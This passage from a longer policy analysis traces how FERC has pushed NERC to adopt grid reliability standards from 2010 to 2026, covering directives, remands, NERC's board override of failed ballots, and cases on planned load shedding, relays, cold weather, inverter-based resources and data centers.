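FERC's *Order Directing NERC to Propose Modification of Electric Reliability Organization Rules* (2010) dealt with the failed ballot. FERC wrote that just over a third of the ballot pool could stop NERC from obeying a directive. A drafting team that disliked a directive could have much the same effect by writing a draft that ignored it. If the ballot pool passed that draft, NERC's board would face a "Hobson's choice" between rejecting it and sending FERC a draft that did not answer the directive.

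FERC's regulations allowed it to fine NERC or even revoke its certification. It chose the milder remedy of using its power over NERC's internal rules. It gave NERC 90 days to propose changes to those rules that would ensure it could comply with directives, and left the details to NERC. FERC also ordered NERC to submit the missing facility-ratings requirement within 90 days of a later decision on those changes.

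NERC and most of the industry's trade associations asked for a rehearing. They mainly argued that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards, a power Congress had deliberately denied it. In 2002 the Senate considered a bill from Senator Tom Daschle that would have let FERC set reliability standards itself. The Senate instead adopted an amendment from Senator Craig Thomas, which gave the job to an industry-run organization and became the basis of section 215. NERC also argued that it could hardly keep a consensus process if participants weren't free to say no.

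Canadian utilities worried instead that some provinces might stop adopting NERC's standards if FERC could decide what the standards required, leaving different rules on each side of the border. Canadian officials had accepted the standards on the understanding that no government could change them alone.

Two Georgia transmission companies went further and argued that NERC only had to consider a directive. They quoted a sentence from Order 693 in which FERC asked only that comments "receive consideration," but they inserted "the Commission's" before "comments." The original sentence was about suggestions from outside parties.

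### What NERC has to do, and what FERC may not do

FERC rejected all of these requests on September 16 in its *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration* (2010). It agreed that it could not prescribe the specific content of a standard and denied that it had tried to. NERC had to respond to a directive but could choose how. If NERC thought FERC's approach was technically unsound, it could submit an alternative, with an explanation of why it would work at least as well. If it thought the directive was a mistake, it could object while FERC was considering it, ask for a rehearing and then go to court. But once a directive was final, a vote could not cancel it, because section 215 provides no way to reject a directive by ballot.

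In the example of the line with the weak switch, NERC could propose another way of warning operators about the cable, but it could not tell FERC that the industry had discussed the matter and decided operators didn't need to know.

FERC also conceded that it should give a clear technical reason for each specific directive, showing how it related to reliability. Morgan Lewis (2010), a law firm, read the order as firm on NERC's duty to respond but softer in tone than the March order. The substance had changed little, since FERC had already allowed equivalent alternatives in Order 693. That rule favors FERC more than it may seem to, because FERC decides whether an alternative is equivalent and can remand one that isn't.

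NERC also asked FERC to drop the facility-ratings directive, arguing that it served markets rather than reliability. FERC refused, partly because the request came three years late. It added that a rule can help the market and also make the grid more reliable.

### How NERC's board can override a failed vote

NERC published three possible rule changes for comment and then combined ideas from the responses into a fourth, which it filed in December 2010. FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2011) approved it on March 17, 2011. The new provision, Section 321 of NERC's rules, applies only when the usual process has failed to produce a standard that answers a directive. It gives NERC's board several options:

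1. If the ballot pool passes a draft that does not answer the directive, the board can send it back to the Standards Committee with instructions.
2. If the ballot pool rejects a draft that does answer it, the board can order a technical conference, any revisions that seem appropriate and a new ballot within 45 days. In the new ballot, no votes without written comments count toward the quorum but not toward the result. A draft that wins two-thirds passes.
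3. If the draft falls short of two-thirds but wins at least 60 percent, the board can ask for comments and then adopt it anyway.
4. If there is still no adequate draft, the board can order the Standards Committee to write one, and have NERC's management write it if the committee fails to. The public gets 45 days to comment, but the industry does not vote.

Before adopting a draft that has not won two-thirds of the vote, the board must find that the draft meets the usual legal test for a standard. It has to consider whether the draft would help reliability, is practical and technically sound, and is worth the cost. If the board can't make that finding, it can still file the draft with FERC and recommend that FERC not put it into force.

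The facility-ratings draft had won 57.37 percent in its second ballot, so it would have missed the 60 percent mark as well. But leaving out no votes cast without comments might have raised it above 60 percent. For example, if all the voters were in one segment and voted 57 to 43 in favor, leaving out 10 such no votes would raise the yes share from 57 to 63 percent, and the board could adopt the draft. If the draft still fell short, the board could have asked NERC's own staff to write the standard.

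The rural cooperatives' association objected to letting NERC's board file a draft that the board opposed. Section 215 refers to NERC filing standards that it "proposes to be made effective," and the association argued that NERC should only have to explain why it had no standard to offer. FERC replied that those words do not apply when it has ordered NERC to submit a standard. FERC also wanted a draft it could approve, along with a full record of the objections.

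FERC can therefore put a standard into force even if both the ballot pool and NERC's board oppose it, as long as someone at NERC has written it. This is probably the closest FERC can get to a backstop rule power. When voters rejected the facility-ratings draft in 2008, the old rule stayed in place. After 2011, they risked getting a rule written by NERC's staff if they rejected a draft, which gave them a reason to compromise even if the board never used its new powers.

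The threat depended on the board's willingness to act, because Section 321 allows the board to take these steps but does not require it to. FERC nevertheless insisted that NERC must use whatever means it has to comply with a directive. NERC said it expected to use the new powers rarely, and they went unused for years. Six other trade associations supported the compromise but asked FERC to issue directives sparingly. Some of them had challenged the 2010 orders in a federal appeals court, but that case was on hold in March 2011, so no court had yet ruled on FERC's reading of the law.

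### How much should FERC defer to NERC?

Moot wrote his article after the September order and before FERC approved the override. He agreed that FERC could not dictate the text of a standard, but thought this limit would mean little if FERC kept ordering changes to most standards. He wanted FERC to use directives mainly for large matters, such as a subject with no standard or a major flaw in an existing one, and to leave the details to NERC.

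He thought FERC should review a draft using roughly the test that courts apply to federal agencies. Under that test, FERC should approve a standard if NERC had explained its choice rationally, even if FERC would have chosen differently. His reasons were that NERC and the industry together know more about the grid than FERC does, that Congress gave them the job of drafting, and that their process offers more chances to take part than FERC's own. He admitted that FERC is more accountable in one respect, since the president appoints its members and Congress oversees them. But he still gave NERC a slight edge on accountability, because the companies that vote on a standard must comply with it.

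But that stake also makes the firms in the nine-firm example want weak rules. When a court defers to an agency, the officials usually don't have to pay for the rule themselves. The voters' expertise is a good reason to trust them on how a switch behaves under load, but a weaker reason to trust them on how much the public's safety is worth.

Moot's strongest example is a directive that seems sensible at first but proves unwise once engineers try to draft the standard it calls for. By then it may be too late to seek rehearing or appeal. Joseph Kelliher, a former FERC chairman, argued that NERC had a duty not to file a standard it thought failed the legal test. FERC answered that NERC could look for an equivalent alternative. The override later gave NERC's board another option, which is to comply with the directive by filing a draft and advise FERC to reject it.

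FERC never adopted Moot's test in these orders, and it declined to define the "due weight" it owes to NERC's expertise. In its rehearing order, FERC wrote that NERC still had to explain the technical basis for a standard, because otherwise FERC would have nothing to give weight to. Moot agreed on this point. He complained that NERC sometimes sent FERC 500 pages of drafts, comments and replies without clearly explaining why the drafters made their choices, and he suggested adding a short summary of the issues and alternatives.

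He also pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which received 2,157 proposed rule changes from its self-regulatory organizations in 2006 and 2007. It rejected about 12 percent on procedural grounds but none on their merits. However, the SEC could also amend those organizations' rules, a power FERC lacks. Congress gave the SEC that power in 1975, after about forty years of experience with a weaker arrangement. The SEC could therefore be more trusting, since it could correct a rule later if that trust was misplaced.

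## Remands and ordered rewrites, 2010 to 2016

On March 31, 2011, two weeks after FERC approved the board override, NERC filed its answer to a four-year-old directive. The directive concerned "footnote b" of a transmission planning standard, which let utilities plan to cut off some customers after a single piece of equipment failed. NERC believed its draft met the directive, so its board had no reason to use the override. FERC disagreed, which led to one of its very few remands.

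### What footnote b allowed

Planners simulate equipment failures years in advance to find out where the grid needs strengthening. Standard TPL-002 required the grid to keep supplying customers on firm service, whose power the utility has no contractual right to interrupt, after the loss of any one line, transformer or generator. Some interruptions are unavoidable. For example, a village fed by a single line loses power when that line fails.

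FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2012), the text of Order 762, reprints the old wording of footnote b. The footnote allowed planned interruptions for "radial customers or some local Network customers" that were "connected to or supplied by the Faulted element or by the affected area," but nobody had defined "the affected area."

Suppose two transformers serve a city that needs 130 megawatts, and each can carry 100. If one fails, the other overloads. The utility could buy a third transformer, or it could plan to disconnect 30 megawatts of customers whenever one fails. Both plans met the standard on a broad reading of the footnote, and disconnecting customers was much cheaper.

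In Order 693, issued in March 2007, FERC said utilities should not be able to plan this way and directed NERC to clarify the footnote. NERC had still not done so by March 18, 2010, when FERC set a deadline of June 30, which it later extended to March 31, 2011. FERC also relaxed its position, saying it would accept a regional difference or a case-by-case exception for customers "at the fringes of various systems" if NERC could justify it technically.

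### The remand

NERC's 2011 draft still let planners cut off customers in "limited circumstances," which it did not define. A planner had to document the interruption and the alternatives, then submit the plan to "review in an open and transparent stakeholder process that includes addressing stakeholder comments." The draft did not limit how many customers a planner could cut off.

NERC said it had no data to support any particular limit, so a number would look arbitrary. It also saw the decision to interrupt local customers as an economic one about quality of service, which state and local authorities already oversaw. NERC's auditors would check only whether the planner had gone through the process, not the decision itself.

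FERC remanded the draft on April 19, 2012, calling it "vague, unenforceable and not responsive" to its earlier directives. Under the draft, a planner could approve its own plan to cut off any number of customers, at any location and voltage, after holding a meeting and answering the comments. An auditor would have no grounds to object. The draft also made nobody responsible for checking the exceptions' combined effect on the grid.

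The California State Water Project, which pumps water across the state, gave FERC a good example of the problem. The project believed it was paying for firm service, but discovered that its transmission planner, without consulting it, was relying on cutting power to its pumps instead of upgrading the grid.

The Bonneville Power Administration, Duke Energy and the transmission company ITC warned that planners would treat any fixed limit on shedding load as permission to shed that much. FERC agreed that a 50-megawatt limit, for example, might lead planners to make shedding 50 megawatts their first response to every problem. Bonneville suggested a percentage of peak demand instead. FERC pointed out that 1 percent of the peak in PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, was about 1,600 megawatts, as much as some entire cities use. FERC recommended combining a numerical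 limit with a review of each case, and ordered NERC to find out how often utilities were using the footnote.

### What came back

NERC filed a new version on February 28, 2013, and FERC approved it on October 17 in Order 786. Under the new text, published in the Federal Register (2013), planned interruptions of this kind may "[i]n no case" exceed 75 megawatts in the United States. In a 2007 outage that First and Faugust describe, the loss of 270 megawatts cut off about 40,000 customers. At that ratio, losing 75 megawatts might cut off around 11,000.

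Planners must also give stakeholders eight categories of information, including the alternatives they considered and how they plan to end the need for the interruption. If the interruption exceeds 25 megawatts or involves 300 kilovolts or more, they must make sure the authorities responsible for retail service do not object. NERC then checks whether the plan could harm the wider grid.

The 75-megawatt limit came from the survey that FERC had ordered. FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2013), its proposal to approve the new version, reports about 80 planned interruptions under the old footnote, with an average of about 25 megawatts and a maximum of about 75. NERC had therefore set the limit at the largest planned interruption it found, and FERC did not expect the number of interruptions to change much. Such a limit is close to the "lowest common denominator" of Order 672,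 which FERC may accept if it protects the grid adequately.

The limit may still have prevented worse plans later. In comments collected by NERC (2012), a public utility in Snohomish County, Washington, argued that the survey "significantly underestimated" the interruptions utilities would need, because it covered only past use and the new standard added more kinds of failure. About a quarter of the existing cases were also large enough to need the extra reviews.

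FERC acknowledged that the new rule differed from its directives but found it an equally effective and efficient way to address its concerns. That is fair if the rule is measured against FERC's relaxed position of 2010. The rule is clearly weaker than FERC's original position in 2007, which was that utilities should not plan such interruptions at all, but it is much stricter than NERC's 2011 draft.

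The process took six years and seven months from directive to approval. NERC took four years to file its first draft, and FERC took almost 13 months to remand it. NERC then revised it in 10 months and FERC approved the revision nearly 8 months later, so the remand added only about a year and a half.

The old footnote remained in force throughout and for two years after approval, while planners prepared for the change, so the 75-megawatt limit did not apply until January 1, 2016. For some types of failure, planners could rely for seven years on interruptions the new standard would otherwise forbid, for example while they built a new line.

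### Why this remand worked

A veto alone can't make firms accept a stricter rule, because they can keep the old one. But the 2007 directive still applied, so NERC had to replace the footnote. If the ballot pool had rejected the new version, NERC's board could have used the override. The new limit was also unlikely to cost existing users of the footnote much.

FERC also had leverage through a larger standard, TPL-001-2, which NERC had filed in October 2011. It combined four planning standards and improved them in several ways, but it contained essentially the same provision on cutting off customers. On the day of the remand, FERC proposed to remand TPL-001-2 as well, and said that fixing this provision would let the other improvements go forward. This gave NERC a good reason to hurry, but it also delayed all the other provisions for a year and a half.

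### Approving a standard and ordering changes

The Transmission Access Policy Study Group, which represents utilities that depend on other companies' lines, shared FERC's concerns about the stakeholder process. But it had asked FERC to accept the draft of footnote b and direct NERC to improve it afterward. FERC replied that it does this only when a standard already meets the legal test, and that it could not say that a draft with such a flawed process did.

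In most other cases FERC did approve first and order changes afterward. The results varied a lot, even among directives in the same order.

#### Relay settings

Protective relays monitor power lines and signal circuit breakers to disconnect a line that has a fault. During the 2003 blackout, many relays disconnected lines that were heavily loaded but had no fault, which helped start the cascade of outages and made it spread faster. NERC wrote a standard, PRC-023-1, to prevent this. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (Order 733, 2010) describes the 13 ways the standard let companies set a relay. Under one option, the relay must not disconnect a line carrying up to 150 percent of its highest seasonal rating.

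The standard covered lines at 200 kilovolts and above, plus lines between 100 and 200 kilovolts that planners designated as critical. FERC had first proposed covering all lines in the lower range, with exceptions for those that were not critical. Every commenter on this point opposed the proposal, according to Moot's *A Modest Proposal for Reforms of the FERC's Reliability and Enforcement Programs*. Companies argued that the proposal would be extremely expensive and might harm reliability.

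In Order 733, issued on March 18, 2010, FERC approved the standard and dropped its proposal to cover every smaller line. It directed NERC to write a rigorous test to determine which smaller lines were critical. FERC expected the test to produce the same list of lines as the original proposal, so the change gave the companies little relief. On rehearing, FERC allowed NERC to propose a different test if it would work equally well.

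FERC approved a revised standard containing such a test in March 2012, two years after the directive. It had also directed NERC to write a separate standard for relays that protect generators and their transformers. The National Law Review's *Electric Reliability Actions at FERC (Federal Energy Regulatory Commission) Open Meeting* (2014) reports that FERC proposed to approve that standard in March 2014, finding that it "adequately" addressed the directive. FERC gave final approval in July, more than four years after Order 733.

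The third directive took the longest. After a disturbance, power flows can swing back and forth for a few seconds before settling, and a relay may mistake a harmless swing for a fault. FERC wanted a standard that would require relays that can distinguish harmless swings from faults and, when necessary, phase out those that cannot. Trade associations argued that NERC had made a technical judgment in leaving power swings out of its draft, and that FERC owed that judgment "due weight." FERC answered that it could give weight to an omission only if NERC had explained it.

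This was a reasonable position, because a drafting team could otherwise avoid FERC's review of a hard problem by not mentioning it. But the standard approved in March 2016, six years after the directive, was narrower than the one FERC had first described. Under it, planners identify the equipment most at risk from power swings, and the owners must check their relays and fix any that fall short.

#### "Identify, assess, and correct"

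In November 2013, FERC approved the fifth version of the cybersecurity standards in Order 791. NERC had added language to 17 requirements saying that companies must carry them out in a way that "identifies, assesses, and corrects" deficiencies. NERC wanted to stop treating every small lapse as a violation. If a company with thousands of devices missed one security patch but found and fixed the mistake, it had arguably complied.

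FERC supported the goal but objected to the wording, because an auditor could not easily tell whether a company that kept missing patches and then correcting the problem was violating the standard. FERC gave NERC a year from the order's effective date to remove or clarify the language. The National Law Review reports that companies had to go ahead with the technical controls in the new standards in the meantime.

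NERC removed the language from all 17 requirements, and FERC approved the revised standards in January 2016, two years and two months after Order 791. In this case FERC got the change it asked for, which was easy to check by looking for the removed words in the revised standards.

#### Physical security

On April 16, 2013, attackers fired rifles at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 transformers. No mandatory standard required utilities to protect substations from this kind of attack. On March 7, 2014, FERC ordered NERC to submit one within 90 days. Owners would have to identify their most critical facilities, assess the threats to them, and carry out a security plan. Someone other than the owner would have to verify the list. The first cybersecurity standards had let companies draw up such lists alone, and most had reported no critical assets.

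NERC filed its draft on May 23, after 77 days. FERC approved it on November 20 in Order 802 but objected to one word. The draft covered facilities whose loss could cause "widespread instability," and FERC worried that owners would use "widespread" to exclude important substations. It told NERC to remove the word or find another solution. NERC removed it, and FERC approved the revised version in July 2015.

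FERC's March order had called for a procedure that would let FERC, as well as the outside verifier, add facilities to an owner's list or remove them. NERC's draft gave FERC no such power. FERC proposed to order a change but dropped the proposal after hearing objections, so on this point the approved standard was weaker than the March order.

The 90-day deadline evidently helped, but the case was also unusual because the attack had alarmed politicians and the public, and FERC expected the standard to cover relatively few facilities. A directive affecting every relay or computer on the grid would probably have taken longer, even with the same deadline.

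### Comparing the two routes

In Order 786, which ended the dispute over footnote b, FERC approved the new planning standard but worried that planners could ignore important maintenance outages, since they had to study only those lasting at least six months. It directed NERC to fix this. The next version did not let planners exclude an outage solely because it was short. FERC approved it on January 23, 2020, according to NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Erratum*. This directive took more than six years to produce an approved standard, whereas NERC had resubmitted the remanded footnote in a year and a half.

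| Case | Power FERC used | Time from directive to approved rule | Result compared with what FERC asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote b | Directive, then remand | 6 years 7 months (18 months from the remand) | Weaker than the 2007 directive; equivalent to FERC's later position |
| Relays on smaller lines | Approval plus directive | 2 years | Equivalent |
| Relays for generators | Approval plus directive | 4 years 4 months | Equivalent |
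| Relays and power swings | Approval plus directive | 6 years | Weaker, since it covers only equipment at particular risk |
| "Identify, assess, and correct" | Approval plus directive | 2 years 2 months | Equivalent; NERC removed the language |
| Physical security | Directive with a 90-day deadline | 8 months | Somewhat weaker, since FERC cannot change an owner's list; NERC removed "widespread" in 2015 |
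| Maintenance outages | Approval plus directive | 6 years 3 months | Equivalent |

None of the seven rules came back stricter than FERC had asked. This fits the nine-firm example, in which the firms have no reason to exceed a directive. FERC's requests may therefore have limited how strict the rules could be, in which case FERC had to know what to ask for.

NERC responded to the remand faster than to most of the directives. One case can't prove that remands are faster, especially since NERC had already spent years on the footnote. A plausible reason for the difference is that NERC still needs approval for the rest of the standard after a remand, whereas after an approval only FERC is still waiting for changes.

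Besides speed, the choice between remand and approval depends on which rule applies in the meantime. During the six years that NERC spent on power swings, companies had to follow the rest of the relay standard as its requirements took effect. A remand in 2010 would have left the grid with no mandatory rule on a known cause of the 2003 blackout. FERC had much less to lose by refusing the footnote b draft, because the old wording was hardly worse. Remand seems best suited to drafts that barely improve on the present rule, and approval with a directive to drafts that are useful but incomplete.

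### How many standards has FERC remanded?

In May 2025, First and Faugust counted three remands of new or modified standards since 2007. FERC had also remanded one definition and three interpretations, which are NERC's official explanations of what an existing requirement means. By comparison, FERC issued 819 directives on reliability standards between January 2007 and March 2016.

FERC has used a remand to get a stricter national rule fewer than three times. The first of the three remands, in 2010, concerned a regional standard for the western grid that its drafters had not adequately supported. The second concerned footnote b.

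The third remand, in 2020, stopped a standard from getting weaker. NERC wanted to retire two requirements in the facility-ratings standard, and FERC accepted NERC's reasons for only one. Because FERC could not approve half of a proposal, it remanded the whole standard. The requirement it kept includes a duty to tell grid operators, on request, about the next-weakest component of certain facilities. The ballot pool had refused to require much the same information in 2008.

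The number may be low partly because remand is a weak tool. It sends NERC, in Moot's words, "back to the drawing board," often after years of work. FERC has sometimes chosen not to remand a standard even when it had serious technical doubts. For example, NERC's revised standard on trees near power lines used the Gallet equation to calculate how far electricity could jump. FERC's staff commissioned a study from a Department of Energy laboratory, which found no evidence that the equation's underlying statistics, derived from transmission towers, worked for trees.

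FERC nevertheless proposed in October 2012 to approve the standard. It accepted NERC's further explanation and noted that the new version was better in other ways, such as covering some critical lines below 200 kilovolts. When it approved the standard in 2013, it ordered NERC to arrange tests and report the results. Approving the standard was probably sensible, since the old rule had problems too, but it shows how strong the case against a draft must be before FERC will remand it.

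Alternatively, the threat of a remand may improve drafts before NERC files them, so that FERC rarely needs to issue one. NERC explains in each filing how the proposed standard meets the criteria in Order 672. FERC's technical staff also follow the drafting and comment informally, so the drafters often have some warning of what the commissioners might reject. Moot thought the staff should put their comments on the most important standards in writing, because drafts were still reaching FERC with major questions unanswered.

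The 819 directives are weaker evidence than they seem against the explanation that NERC wrote its drafts to satisfy FERC. More than half of them came from two orders, Order 693 and Order 706, which reviewed standards that NERC had drafted before FERC had ruled on any. FERC issued fewer directives after 2010, perhaps because the drafts improved or perhaps because FERC became less demanding. In 2013 it withdrew 41 outstanding directives as unnecessary.

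TPL-001-2, the larger planning standard that FERC proposed to remand in 2012, is the clearest sign that the threat of remand can work. NERC replaced it before FERC made a final decision, so it is not among the three remands. But FERC had just remanded the same provision in another standard, and NERC knew exactly what to change. A general fear of remand is much harder to detect. Researchers would have to compare drafting teams' early versions with the ones they sent to a ballot, and check whether the changes followed warnings from FERC's staff.

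## Deadlines and board overrides, 2016 to 2026

By 2016, NERC had dealt with 773 of FERC's 819 directives and wanted to slow down. First and Faugust recount that NERC and the industry argued for a "steady state," saying that the hundred or so standards in force were already clear and comprehensive and that companies needed time to get used to them. FERC was sympathetic. In 2012 it had invited NERC to look for requirements it could do without, and it eventually let NERC retire 104 of them.

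FERC kept ordering new standards on some threats. In 2016, for example, it ordered one on tampering with the equipment and software that utilities buy. First and Faugust think FERC did this when a threat was significant and NERC seemed unlikely to deal with it in time. FERC never stated such a test. Cold weather would probably have met it, but FERC did not order a cold-weather standard for ten years.

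### Ten years of voluntary guidelines

After a freeze in the Southwest in February 2011, NERC started work on a cold-weather standard. In 2013 its Reliability Issues Steering Committee, which ranks risks to the grid, called extreme weather a "low priority." The committee thought the freeze had caused only isolated problems and that NERC's voluntary guidelines were enough. NERC then dropped the project, a decision First and Faugust call "perhaps one of the most regrettable missteps" it has made.

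Another freeze in 2014 led to more guidelines and some training seminars. NERC started a new standards project only after a further freeze in 2018. As of 2019, a third of the plant owners and operators in one survey "still had no winterization provisions."

FERC shares the blame, because it could have ordered a standard at any time after 2011. It ordered one for physical security less than eleven months after the attack on the Metcalf substation.

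In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants across Texas and the south-central states. Grid operators had to make the largest controlled power cuts in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024).

In June 2021, NERC filed the standard it had begun after the 2018 freeze, and FERC approved it in August without ordering any changes. The standard required plant owners to prepare a cold-weather plan, inspect their plants every year, train their staff and tell grid operators how cold it could get before a plant might fail. A plant could still freeze even if its owner met all of these requirements.

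### Three versions of a freeze-protection rule

EOP-012-1, which NERC filed in October 2022, went further. It required owners to calculate an "Extreme Cold Weather Temperature" for each plant, then either make sure the plant could run at that temperature or write a plan to fix it.

FERC approved the standard on February 16, 2023, two years after the Texas outages, but found several loopholes in it. The standard applied only to plants that met tests such as "continuous run" and "four hours or more," and FERC worried that these tests left out plants the grid depended on. Owners could also excuse themselves by declaring a "technical, commercial, or operational" constraint. The standard did not define these constraints, and nobody had to check the declarations. Existing plants had up to five years to comply, and the repairs in an owner's plan had no deadline. FERC gave NERC twelve months to fix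 these problems.

In late 2023 the ballot pool rejected a revised draft of the cold weather standard. NERC's *Board Urges Action on Cold Weather Standard* reports that board chair Ken DeFontes said he was disappointed with the vote and cited an "overwhelming need" for strong protections. Utility Dive reported that the board might have to act on its own to meet FERC's deadline. A later draft passed, and NERC filed it on February 16, 2024, the day it was due.

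The threat of an override may have helped NERC meet the deadline, but the draft still had a large loophole. Under EOP-012-2, an owner could skip a freeze-protection measure for any of three reasons:

- similar plants in similar climates had not broadly adopted it
- it could not be expected to work
- it was not possible at "reasonable cost consistent with good business practices"

The rule exempted measures that similar plants had not adopted, so its requirements depended on what the industry was already doing. If most owners in a region had never heated a certain pipe, no owner there had to heat it.

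A council of grid operators asked FERC to remand the draft, arguing that no auditor could judge whether a cost was reasonable. Its members have to keep the grid running when plants freeze, but they don't pay to protect the plants. NERC replied that if the rule cost too much, some owners might choose not to run their plants in cold weather, which would make the grid less reliable. The Transmission Access Policy Study Group, which had wanted changes to footnote b, took NERC's side this time. It said that without a cost exemption, owners would have to winterize at any price.

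FERC agreed with the grid operators about the wording. It noted that it had removed "reasonable business judgment" from the cybersecurity standards in 2008 for similar reasons. It accepted that some retrofits might cost too much, but wanted NERC to define those cases. However, it refused to remand the draft, because EOP-012-1 would then have taken effect on October 1, 2024, with even vaguer exemptions. FERC approved EOP-012-2 in June 2024 and gave NERC nine months to do the following:

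1. remove every reference to cost and good business practices, and replace them with objective criteria
2. check each constraint that an owner declares
3. shorten and clarify the deadlines for repairs
4. approve any extension of those deadlines in advance
5. review declared constraints more often than every five years

FERC also suggested some of the content, such as that an owner might qualify for an exemption by attesting that a plant would retire within two years, or that compliance would force it to. NERC could still propose an equally effective alternative, but First and Faugust acknowledge that when FERC describes a problem and how to fix it, this "necessarily drives potential solutions."

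The ballot pool rejected two drafts of EOP-012-3. NERC reported that the second won 44.54 percent of the vote, about two points more than the first. In January 2025 the board invoked the override, and it later adopted a version that had not won a ballot (RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard*). NERC filed the standard in April, shortly after FERC's original deadline of March 27, and FERC (2025) approved it in September.

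FERC approved the first binding cold-weather rule ten and a half years after the 2011 freeze. Under the schedule it approved in 2024, existing plants had until October 2025 to be able to run in extreme cold or have a plan to do so. That deadline came more than 14 years after the freeze and almost five years after the Texas outages. EOP-012-2 then gave owners two years to modify existing equipment and four years to install new equipment, so some of the work could have waited until 2029. FERC therefore wanted shorter deadlines in the next version.

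### Solar, wind and batteries

NERC's board had first used the override in 2024, 13 years after FERC approved it, for a standard on "inverter-based resources." These are solar farms, wind farms and batteries that connect to the grid through power electronics rather than a large spinning generator. When a fault briefly changes the grid's voltage or frequency, the electronics may disconnect a solar farm to protect it. If many solar farms disconnect at once, a small fault can cause a serious loss of power. "Ride-through" standards require equipment to stay connected during such disturbances.

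In October 2023, FERC issued Order 901 because it thought NERC was moving too slowly on these resources. The order covered data sharing, computer models, grid studies and performance during disturbances. First and Faugust count more than 60 directives in it. FERC had given detailed instructions before, but mostly to correct standards that NERC had already written. Order 901 set out much of the content of a family of standards before NERC drafted them. NERC had to file the standards each November from 2024 to 2026, and FERC expected all of them to be in force well before 2030.

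The ride-through standard, PRC-029-1, was due in the first stage, but voters rejected it several times. They disagreed about which existing plants to exempt because changing their hardware would be too expensive. With the deadline approaching, NERC used the mildest of its override powers and held a technical conference in September 2024. The drafting team revised the standard, which then passed its last ballot. The board adopted it in the ordinary way, and NERC filed it on time.

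The later stages went more smoothly. NERC's board adopted the last of the modeling standards on October 31, 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, and FERC approved them in February 2026 in its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). Texas RE reported that drafts for the final stage, on planning and operational studies, had also passed ballots by August 2026.

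### Did the override make the rules stricter?

The board does not appear to have used the override again since January 2025. In both cases the override helped produce a standard that voters had been blocking, but there is little sign that the final text was stricter than the drafts they had rejected. The ride-through draft passed only after more changes, which probably made it more lenient, since the objectors were worried about cost. For the cold-weather standard, RTO Insider's *EOP-012* reports that industry commenters mostly supported the draft that followed the override, although several wanted further revisions. Most commenters would probably have opposed that draft if it had been much stricter than the one voters had just rejected.

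The two rejections of EOP-012-3 are also hard to reconcile with the nine-firm example, in which firms vote for a stricter draft because they expect something worse if it fails. The voters on EOP-012-3 knew the board could act without them, yet more than half of the weighted vote went against the draft. They may have expected the board's version to be no worse for them. If so, they had nothing to lose by voting no, and doing so gave them another chance to comment.

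Without the override, EOP-012-2 and its cost exemption would have remained in force for as long as voters kept rejecting the standard's replacement. The override seems better at preventing a veto than at getting voters to accept stricter rules.

### Faster approvals

FERC also set a deadline for a cybersecurity standard. Most earlier standards had focused on keeping attackers out of a utility's network, so an intruder who got in with a stolen password or through a compromised software update might move around unnoticed. In January 2023, FERC's Order 887 gave NERC 15 months to write a standard for monitoring traffic inside the networks of more important facilities.

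FERC approved the result, CIP-015-1, in June 2025. It then told NERC to extend the monitoring to some systems outside the protected network, including those that control who can enter a site or log in. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) lists the revised version, CIP-015-2, for adoption in June 2026.

In June 2023, FERC's Order 896 required a standard on planning the transmission grid for extreme heat and cold. The standard had to require planners to study how the grid would cope and write a plan to fix any serious weakness. FERC also wanted planners to share these plans with the state or local authorities responsible for retail service.

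| Subject | FERC's order | Deadline for NERC to file | Time from order to approved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring inside networks | January 2023 | 15 months | 2 years 5 months |
| Freeze protection | February 2023 | 12 months, then 9 more after the June 2024 order | 2 years 7 months |
| Planning for extreme weather | June 2023 | 18 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Ride-through for solar, wind and batteries | October 2023 | November 2024 | 1 year 9 months |
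| Computer models of solar, wind and batteries | October 2023 | November 2025 | 2 years 4 months |

The seven cases that began between 2007 and 2014 took a median of four years and four months, while none of these five took longer than two years and seven months. Deadlines probably explain some of the difference. But NERC also had far fewer outstanding directives than in 2010, when it still had almost 400, and the deaths in Texas had made delay harder to defend.

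### NERC changes its own procedures

NERC also changed its rules to make standards easier to pass. In November 2023, FERC approved an extension of the override that lets the board order a standard in "extraordinary circumstances" when the usual process fails to produce one, even without a FERC directive. NERC gave up its accreditation from the American National Standards Institute, which had limited how far it could depart from the usual process. It told FERC that the accreditation had no further benefit for reliability.

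A year later, NERC proposed to hold off on penalties for a period after some new standards take effect. It thought companies were stalling drafts partly because they feared fines for early mistakes. The grace period may well win more yes votes, but it also means companies can at first break those standards without penalty.

Whether the planned voting body of around 24 members leads to stricter standards depends on who gets the seats. If the same interests hold them in the same proportions, the deciding voter may be no more willing to accept a strict rule, and the change would mainly speed up the process.

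### Data centers

NERC's rules have almost always applied to companies that own or operate power plants and transmission lines, rather than to their customers. Data centers are now large enough to make this a problem. When the voltage dips, a data center may switch to its own backup power, and if many switch at once, the grid suddenly has far more generation than it needs. According to the law firm Steptoe, a transmission line fault on July 10, 2024 caused about 1,500 megawatts of data-center load to drop off the grid at once, and most of it did not return for hours.

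On April 1, 2026, NERC proposed to register data centers and cryptocurrency mines, which would make them subject to its standards. The proposal covered sites that use at least 20 megawatts and connect to the grid at 60 kilovolts or more. Later that month, NERC's board approved an alert listing "essential actions" to reduce the risks from these sites. NERC addressed it to transmission companies and grid operators because the data centers were not yet registered.

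On July 16, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until December 31 to file its first standards for these loads. NERC had already planned to file by then, and Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) notes that the order simply made that schedule mandatory. FERC wanted more certainty than "voluntary timelines" could provide.

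The order set a firm deadline but included very little detail about what the standards should require. FERC asked for near-term measures to reduce known risks and acknowledged that NERC's understanding of the problem was still developing. Order 901, by contrast, contained dozens of instructions. FERC had therefore become more consistent about setting deadlines, but it gave specific instructions only when it knew enough about a problem to say what it wanted.

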